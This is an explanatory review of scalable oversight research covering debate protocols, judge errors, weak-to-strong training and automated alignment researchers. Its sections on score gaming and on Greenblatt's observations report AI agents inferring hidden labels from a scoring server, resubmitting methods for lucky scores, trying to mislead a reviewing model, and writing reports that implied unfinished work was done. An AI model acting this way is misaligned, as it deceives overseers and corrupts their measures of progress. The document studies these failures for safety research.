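Letting Bob answer with probabilities makes things harder for honest provers. Suppose a sound argument has 50 steps that must all be right, and Bob gives each one a 98% chance. If he treats the steps as independent, the chance that they are all right is about 36%, so he can call the conclusion doubtful. Alice can't gain much by challenging him, because his estimate for each step is off by only two percentage points.

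The guarantee for honest provers therefore applies only to stable arguments. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being the opposite of what it should be. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, however these errors are combined,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support, with the conclusion decided by majority. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. If the studies were split 50 to 49, one wrong study would be enough, and *ρ* would be 50. When every one of *q* steps in an argument has to be right, *ρ* equals *q*, so a long chain of deductions is not stable, although evidence with plenty of redundancy can be.

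If a true claim has no stable argument, an honest prover may lose. An honest estimator can still defeat false claims, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. The first version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected in a July 2026 revision. The corrected guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions rather than for each one, and the strategy the estimator needs may depend on the prover's.

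In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues removed both limitations with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*). Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers are sound and support her conclusion, and that a majority settles the matter. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim. If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, one false claim could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case, he can win instead by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

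The claim about each paper may need its own supporting claims. With three such levels, Bob reaches a false claim in about one debate in 64, so roughly 290 debates give him a 99% chance of catching at least one false claim. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims. However, everyone must agree in advance that a majority of papers settles the question, and in research that may be the very point in dispute.

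Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers without assuming anything about how they reach them. Researchers would need to make such assumptions to extend debate to less stable arguments.

### How much must the judge read?

Human time is scarce, even when debaters can find every flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of it a debate needs by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly.

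Their main technique resembles cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from the steps before it. The judge reads which step Bob means, Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a computation with *s* steps, this requires at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. A million steps need about 23 bits, and a million million need about 43. More generally, any problem that an efficient debate can decide needs a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The paper's headline figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input is the minimum when every bit of the input matters, and some problems may need several times as many.

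This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and we don't know whether it holds without that assumption. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than hours. A judge can look up one result in a computation almost instantly, but might need a day to decide whether one step in a research argument is sound.

People also make mistakes when checking claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a protocol with one model and a fallible human, in which a claim must pass every check. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but give a true claim more chances to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and any mistake leads to rejection, a true claim has only a 67% chance of passing 20 checks. The guarantee also needs a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. Someone checking a conference timetable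 can get such a limit by choosing entries at random, but it is much harder to say how often a badly designed experiment would pass a reviewer's inspection.

### Errors that the judge always makes

Taking the majority of several verdicts can correct a judge's random errors, but not an error the judge makes every time it is asked the same question. Debate can make such errors more harmful, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards a question the judge gets wrong.

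In the prime-counting debate, suppose the judge is right about every number except 91, which it always calls prime. Alice claims there are 82,026 primes. She gives one too many for every interval that contains 91 and the correct count for every other interval. Bob can challenge only the false figures, so each round brings the debate closer to 91, where the judge's error makes it rule for Alice. She can win this way every time, even though the judge is right about 99.9999% of the numbers.

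The theorems do not rule this out. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, formal work on debate usually defines correctness by human judgements. At best, debate leads to the conclusion that the judge's own answers would support if the judge could examine every item, which is 82,026 for a judge who thinks that 91 is prime.

Real judges have consistent weaknesses too, such as the susceptibility to rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues measured. They estimated similar effects for the four kinds of device, from 7.1 to 11.1 percentage points. The sample was too small to establish the effect of any one device, but a debater who can choose among them has several ways to exploit the judge.

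Carro and colleagues report that *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If three judges each misjudge a different number, the majority is still right about every number. If two share an error, Alice can steer the debate there. A jury is therefore vulnerable when most of its members get the same question wrong, and adding language models may not prevent this. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of judges from different model families were not independent when the judges shared a prompt.

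It also helps to ask questions whose answers a few wrong verdicts cannot change. Suppose Alice claims that there are at least 83,000 primes, which is 975 too many. One misjudged number can't make up the difference, so Bob can steer the debate towards a number that the judge gets right. To be sure of winning, Alice would need at least 975 numbers that the judge wrongly calls prime. But 975 is fewer than one in a thousand of the numbers being judged, so a judge could be more than 99.9% accurate and still be vulnerable.

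*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Geoffrey Irving, 2025) discusses this kind of protection. It considers a protocol that tolerates wrong answers to a small fraction *ε* of questions. Wei Dai asked in the comments how anyone would decide what *ε* should be. Ordinary accuracy tests can't determine *ε* for a language-model judge, because even the accurate judges accepted a lone opening brace.

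### An attempt to train prover–estimator debate

The guarantees for prover–estimator debate do not cover the simpler debates that Kenton and colleagues used in training. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the prover–estimator protocol itself.

The researchers used reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model served as the prover and the estimator, and much stronger commercial models replaced the human judge at the last step. They trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger models' verdicts, and rewarded the prover for exposing poor estimates and for breaking questions down in ways that led to correct answers.

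Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities did not improve consistently. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

The debates departed from the theory in several ways. Stability requires subclaims that support the original claim, but the prover's subclaims were often off topic. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The stronger models' verdicts were noisy, so rewards were only weakly related to correctness. These problems reinforced one another, because incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, and unreliable verdicts then give both debaters poor feedback.

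Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because training may not find the honest strategy even if it is the best one in a game. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, since the models were very small and could barely produce a coherent debate. Training the largest one for only 120 iterations took four days. The debates were also shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment does not show whether prover–estimator debate can solve the problem it was designed to solve.

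## What have automated alignment researchers achieved, and how was their work checked?

Some alignment research doesn't need a judge, because a program can score the result. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators gave such problems to AI agents, and in both the agents scored higher than human researchers. The first problem, about weak supervision itself, goes back to a 2023 experiment.

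### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

Burns and colleagues studied what a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, including the wrong ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. In nearly every test, the larger model was more accurate than the small one, which it could not have been if it had simply copied the small model's answers. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

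Their explanation is that the strong model already knows a lot about the task, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 70% right. If its mistakes follow no simple pattern, the rule that best fits its labels may still be whether the review is positive, and a strong model that already understands reviews can learn that rule without copying the mistakes.

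When a teacher of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR), measured from the teacher's accuracy, was typically about 0.5. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest teacher and the strongest student. But ordinary training usually gave a PGR of only about 0.1 when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as reward models do in RLHF.

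Students learned some of their teachers' errors. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the labels more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds that also suggest students are limited by the teacher's quality and by overfitting to its labels.

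Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the judge's verdicts as they are and relies on the student to learn what the judge was aiming at, whereas debate tries to make the verdicts more accurate. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, suggested several ways to use both in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In one, people judge a set of debates, and a strong model learns from their judgements how to judge new ones.

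Leike also had reservations about using the method on questions nobody can check. Doing so takes a "leap of faith", and a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking it, which makes this a natural moment for the model to turn on them. He preferred to use the method in a supporting role, such as checking a model trained in another way. His team had not yet studied what happens when a policy is trained against a reward model built with this method.

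### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Both were Qwen models, the weak one with half a billion parameters and the strong one with four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each could propose ideas, write code, train models and share findings with the others on a forum. The correct labels stayed on a separate server, which scored the agents' predictions and returned a PGR.

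Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents could invent new methods and worked far more hours, but cheap labor is much of the reason to automate research.

Each agent started with a vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. When agents started without one, they soon settled on similar ideas and progressed more slowly, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

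One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how far to trust the teacher on each example:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Note which way it leans and how much its opinion varies.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples like this one, given its confidence and whether the strong model agrees with it.
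3. Combine the two opinions into a probability that each reply is the better one.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained model's predictions to improve the estimates, and go through the cycle again.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher chooses B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such examples, the probability that A is better falls to

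(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

and the training label becomes B. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time, the probability is still about 0.61, and the label stays with A. The method therefore overrules the teacher mainly where the teacher is unreliable.

One of the simpler successful methods trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It reached 0.68.

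### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect choosing their methods on the test questions. The 0.97 result therefore probably overstates how well the methods work. A better test is whether they work on tasks that were not used in the search.

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematics answers and computer programs, adjusting only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double that of the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

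The researchers also tried the method described above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's opinions poorly by making it choose between A and B without any reasoning. They tried only one method, so its failure is little evidence about the others. The failure is consistent with their observation that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

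### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each question, because that answer was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest, or used the scoring server's responses to work out some of the hidden labels.

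None of the authors had predicted the loopholes that the agents exploited. When the authors closed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it found an exploit.

Running a program to label it counted as cheating here only because the experiment was meant to prepare for tasks where no such test exists. It is a good way to find out whether a program works, and its labels are more accurate than the teacher's, so a judge that looked only at accuracy would have approved it. Tests on harder or unfamiliar questions did not expose these shortcuts either, because the same patterns held there. Someone had to read the method and know the purpose of the research to reject them.

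### Ten alignment failures

The second study, by Chen and colleagues, first appeared in August 2026 and now has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behaviour out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about half an hour of training on a single chip, and the agents could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

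Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated *c*, the share of the distance between the model's original score and a perfect score that the method closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares:

score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. The agents therefore needed a single method that improved results on every benchmark.

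The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The table gives the share of the gap that the best method closed. The human column includes ideas that damaged the model's other abilities too much to pass the study's checks.

| Failure | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% |
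| Deception | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | none proposed |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | 40% | none proposed |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | none proposed |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers described an idea and never saw it run, while the agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best. Selecting the best result also favours lucky scores. In its summary of the study, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception, averaged over several runs, with an average of 20% for the human proposals. The difference looks much smaller against the best human idea, which closed 68% at the first attempt. But giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve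 their results, so they seem to have needed little help choosing a direction.

The gains also appeared outside the benchmarks the agents were optimising. For all ten failures, the top method improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods still worked when the researchers used them to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri. In these tests, one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation.

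### What the checks could miss

The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% and −12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three teams that each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark got similar results. An agent that reported only the benchmark it optimised would have shown a large gain despite almost no general improvement.

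Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a safer model. On Petri's 10-point deception scale, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they could not tell whether the benefit of higher benchmark scores had levelled off.

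The study rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check used only a few hundred test questions, so it usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's scores for following instructions, and the winning method on reward hacking lowered its mathematics score by ten points. The first version of the paper described the methods as "preserving" general capability, and the current version describes them as "largely preserving" it.

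A separate experiment shows how much checking agents' work depends on anticipating their shortcuts. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and Petri was used to score the results. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but its model refused more harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this shortcut and added a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without that check, a less helpful model would have counted as a safer one.

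The researchers caught less cheating than in the earlier study, though they may have missed some. They found attempts in 39 of 1,601 records of the agents' work. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Some records fell into more than one group. None of the reported results came from these attempts.

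In this part of the study, a slightly weaker model did judge a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 read the records, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases it flagged. We can't tell from the 39 confirmed cases how many others Sonnet missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its evidence.

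### A weaker researcher and a stronger model

In most of these experiments, a powerful agent improved a much smaller model. Chen and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The two models score 156 and 158, respectively, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Opus had already received some alignment training before Sonnet started, and the scores cover only these ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full process.

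The evidence is also less independent than in the main experiments, because Sonnet was optimising the Petri score itself, whereas Petri had previously tested methods that the agents developed on other benchmarks. To prevent two obvious ways of gaming the score, the researchers rejected methods that made Opus refuse harmless requests more often or show more awareness that it was in a test. They could not rule out subtler ways of exploiting the model that assigned the ratings, and the experiments on judge hacking showed that these can be hard to detect.

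### The score did most of the judging

Wen and colleagues checked the research with hidden labels, and Chen and colleagues mainly used benchmarks. Neither study used a weak judge to decide whether the research was good. Language models graded some of the benchmark answers, but this is a much narrower task than judging research. A model can often detect whether a reply helps with a harmful request even if it can't determine whether a training method has made another model honest.

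The two studies show that agents can carry out alignment research when people have already chosen a numerical measure of success that is hard to fake. They provide much less evidence about research that has no such measure.

Judging ideas by reading them seems to be a poor substitute for scoring their results. Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. When the researchers had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, many that sounded principled did not work. Leike's experience was more encouraging. He writes that he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalisation himself, but he and his colleagues quickly saw it was worth pursuing once Burns proposed it. Recognising a promising direction may well be easier than coming up with one, but it is also less demanding than knowing whether the finished research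 is correct.

With the PGR and tests on new tasks to help them, Wen and colleagues also found it much quicker to understand and verify the agents' solutions than it would have been to invent them. They expect this advantage to shrink if agents are trained only for results. Future methods might score well for reasons that people cannot follow; the researchers call this "alien science".

Agents might be able to create the missing measures themselves. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for other research agents. Working alone, it built one that was too easy to distinguish good agents from better ones, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. When a person gave it a one-sentence instruction for a benchmark on whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, the score was 83. With detailed instructions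 and a selection of sources, the score fell to 66.

A low score does not show that a benchmark is good, because impossible or broken tasks also produce low scores. Li and colleagues therefore had Muse Spark check the benchmarks for validity, so the same model built and approved them. They ran the fully independent version only once, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. Still, the experiment suggests that people contribute most when deciding what to measure and how, a stage that was complete in the two Anthropic studies before the agents began.

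### Would better weak-to-strong training unlock the rest?

Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would "unlock bootstrapping" on problems without a measurable outcome. Agents would first develop a training method on tasks with hidden labels. People would then label examples of a fuzzy task, such as judging research plans, as well as they could. A strong model trained with this method on the imperfect labels would, if it generalised well, judge research plans better than the people who wrote the labels. It could then help to train and check automated researchers.

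The most doubtful step is the move to a task without an answer key. One of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but made performance worse on code, and another made no measurable difference on a production model. Wen and colleagues could tell because they had the correct answers. If a method failed in the same way on research plans, it could produce a judge worse than its human teachers, and nobody could detect this by calculating the PGR. Success on many different tasks would make such a failure less likely, but the agents' methods have not yet succeeded that widely.

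The strong model must also already have the ability that the weak labels are supposed to draw out, because better training on those labels cannot recover knowledge the model lacks. A model trained on thousands of film reviews can recognize a positive one. It is an open question whether current models can recognize a convincing alignment experiment as reliably, and people may not be able to either.

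A strong model may be more likely to copy human errors than those of a small model. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, and their early experiments suggested that students generalise better when the mistakes are difficult to imitate. But human mistakes may be easy for a language model to imitate, because most of its training consists of predicting what people write. If researchers tend to overrate a certain kind of evidence, the model may easily learn to do the same, and confidence in its own predictions would not help if it shared the mistake.

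PGR measures a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples, but some very accurate judges turned out to have flaws that a policy could exploit in training. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, and Wen and colleagues' score did not test for such flaws either. A method could therefore recover nearly all of the performance gap and still produce a judge that an automated researcher would learn to fool.

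A more modest version of the argument avoids some of these problems. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve methods for evaluating harder research, including scalable oversight and ways to detect scheming. For example, agents could compare hundreds of debate rules on questions with known answers, or search for new ways to fool a judge so that developers could fix them. This would be useful even if weak-to-strong supervision remained unsolved, and people could check each improvement before relying on it. The benefit would depend on how closely the test questions resembled the research the judge would eventually assess.

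## Which parts of alignment research can a weak judge not check?

When research has no answer key or benchmark, somebody has to read it and decide whether it is right. The hope that a weaker judge could do this rests on the general claim that judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied this claim to alignment in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He argued that if AI systems write most of the research, people can concentrate on evaluating it, with help from AI assistants.

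Leike points to many fields where judging work is easier than doing it. For a large class of mathematical problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most computer scientists believe it can't always find one quickly. Football fans can tell which team is winning without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. But these judges rely mostly on a checking procedure, a scoreboard, or a product they can try. Leike gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers can't tell whether a pill contains what its label promises without laboratory equipment, so the market is full of poor products.

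Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. A paper typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, because they will agree more often if both overrate the same kind of weak evidence. Leike claims only that judging whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

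He also names exceptions. Deceptive work may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious researcher can plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the source of random numbers during training, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would approve the code. Judging is also harder when the reviewer can't try things out. If a program might be dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw by reading it.

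A reader of Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* raised the more basic objection that rewarding research that looks good to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. The experiments on judge hacking support this even for mathematics, where checking should be easy. How much easier it is to judge work than to produce it therefore depends on the producer, and the gap shrinks when the producer has trained against the judge.

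### Tasks that people systematically misjudge

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are bad at judging some of the most important tasks in alignment research. The research has to end in a calibrated overall safety assessment, meaning that if developers give each of many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred should actually be scheming.

Crisp tasks are easy to judge, and so are some fuzzy ones. Nobody can state an exact rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people still get it right. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people are both unsure and wrong in a consistent direction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Asking more of them would not have corrected the mistake. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

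Science often recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute explains why this may not work for alignment. The most direct feedback is often the least safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may be misleading. Developers who want a more capable model can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones, for example by letting an AI system trade with pretend money, then with real money, and seeing how much it makes. But the direct test of whether a superhuman model is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

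Nobody can observe in advance how a more capable model will behave when it has real power, so alignment researchers study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of what happens inside a model. A judge can confirm the results of these studies, but not how well they represent the behavior of that later model.

Bowkis and colleagues name two other tasks that people judge badly: combining many uncertain results into one estimate, and deciding which research directions deserve more effort. Work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to invent and how to interpret ambiguous responses. A judge that checks only the code and the totals will miss poor choices in any of these.

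### Why the researcher need not be scheming

The argument holds even without sabotage, which Bowkis and colleagues set aside. Suppose reviewers consistently put too much trust in honesty tests that a model can recognise as tests. An agent that learns from their approval will produce a lot of evidence from such tests and may also give it too much weight. It can report every result truthfully and still reach the wrong conclusion. A judge that learned from the same reviewers will probably accept that conclusion, and showing that the agent isn't scheming would not reveal the mistake.

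Current models already mislead people about hard-to-check work, without any sign of a long-term plan. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that skipped the hard parts of a project and then wrote reports implying they had finished. He attributes this mainly to training that rewarded looking successful. Other instances of the model, acting as reviewers, often believed the reports, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated also tended to look better while achieving less, so reviewers' scores could be a poor guide to progress.

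These are one researcher's impressions, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult tasks. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the result.

People also make systematic errors in research, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to think AI errors will be harder to spot. The best supported is optimisation pressure, which also causes judge hacking. When a model is trained on reviewers' approval, the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss.

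Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. In the paper's example, an agent puts the words "scheming test" in a file name, which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human mistakes may not think to check file names. In future, agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow at all. The evidence for these two reasons is thinner, mostly examples and plausible speculation.

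The other two reasons are that agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and that their mistakes are more likely to be related. Copies of one model share everything they learned in training, including its errors. Using different models only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may be due to faulty answer keys or tempting wrong options.

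Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Such a judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct, and it underrated stronger models.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than their agreement with the human ratings would explain, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results do not show whether this overlap came from similar training, a tendency to read instructions too literally, or disagreement among the human raters.

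### Ten favourable papers

Related errors can ruin a safety assessment even if each piece of research is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers that each give evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, all relying on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. They give no figures, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose that the chance of scheming was 20% before anyone wrote the papers. If the model is safe, each paper is certain to come out favourable. If it is scheming, each has a 50% chance of doing so. When all ten are favourable and a judge treats them as independent, Bayes' rule gives

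P(scheming) = (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8) ≈ 0.00024

or about 0.024%. Now suppose that the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every paper will come out favourable whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that a scheming model gets ten favourable papers is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

instead of about 0.001. Putting this into the same rule gives a 2.5% chance of scheming, about a hundred times higher.

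| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming, treated as independent | Chance of scheming, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Someone who read only one paper would hardly notice the problem, because the two estimates differ by one percentage point. Judging each paper more carefully wouldn't solve it. The shared assumption raises the chance that a paper about a scheming model is favourable from 50% to 55%. A judge that knew this figure exactly but still treated the papers as independent would put the chance of scheming at 0.06%, about 40 times too low.

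More papers of the same kind would barely help, because the estimated chance of scheming can't fall below 2.4% however many the agents write. Testing the shared assumption is much more useful. An experiment that reduced the assumption's chance of being false from 10% to 1% would lower the estimate to about 0.3%.

A cautious developer might respond by trusting all AI-written papers less. Suppose they assume that each paper has an 80% chance of being favourable even if the model is scheming. After ten favourable papers, they would estimate a 2.6% chance of scheming, which happens to be about right. After 50, their estimate would fall to 0.0004%, when the true figure is still 2.4%. A fixed discount on each paper therefore doesn't work when agents produce hundreds of papers.

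In practice, the links between papers are harder to find than in this example. Some will be obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, but others may involve an assumption that nobody has noticed. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

### Why debate and decomposition do not yet handle this

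Debate works best when a false conclusion depends on at least one false item, as in the prime-counting example. In the ten-paper example, every paper may be accurate and its uncertainty honestly reported, but the judge combines them incorrectly.

A critic could still point out the shared theory, but the judge would then have to decide how likely the theory is to be false and how much of the evidence would fail if it were. These are fuzzy questions too. A critic can find a shared assumption behind almost any body of research, including sound research, so finding one doesn't show that the research is flawed. If the critic is a copy of the agent that wrote the papers, it may take the same assumption for granted and never mention it.

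Checking the papers two at a time could miss a link between their errors. If you toss two coins and record whether they match, you have three results: the two tosses and the match. Any two of these are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Errors in research can be related in the same way. Ten papers form only 45 pairs, but they form 1,013 groups of two or more.

Prover–estimator debate comes closest to dealing with the problem, because its stability condition has to hold however the errors in the subclaims are related. But this also means that independent confirmation does little to strengthen its guarantee. Suppose a conclusion needs the support of more than half of ten papers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, five or more papers would be wrong only about 0.2% of the time. If the errors could be related in any way, the chance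 could be as high as 20%. That bound is too weak for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model, and a tighter bound requires knowing how the errors are related.

Dividing the assessment into smaller tasks has a similar limitation. One task might be to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about Agent N+1, and experts could easily disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues think that decomposition is still worthwhile if each smaller judgement is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Having an agent select a few key papers would leave fewer links between pieces of evidence to work out, but people would have to trust its selection. Safety engineers in other fields sometimes map these links in a network of probabilities, which could help with the links that somebody has thought of.

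### Where a weak judge helps most and least

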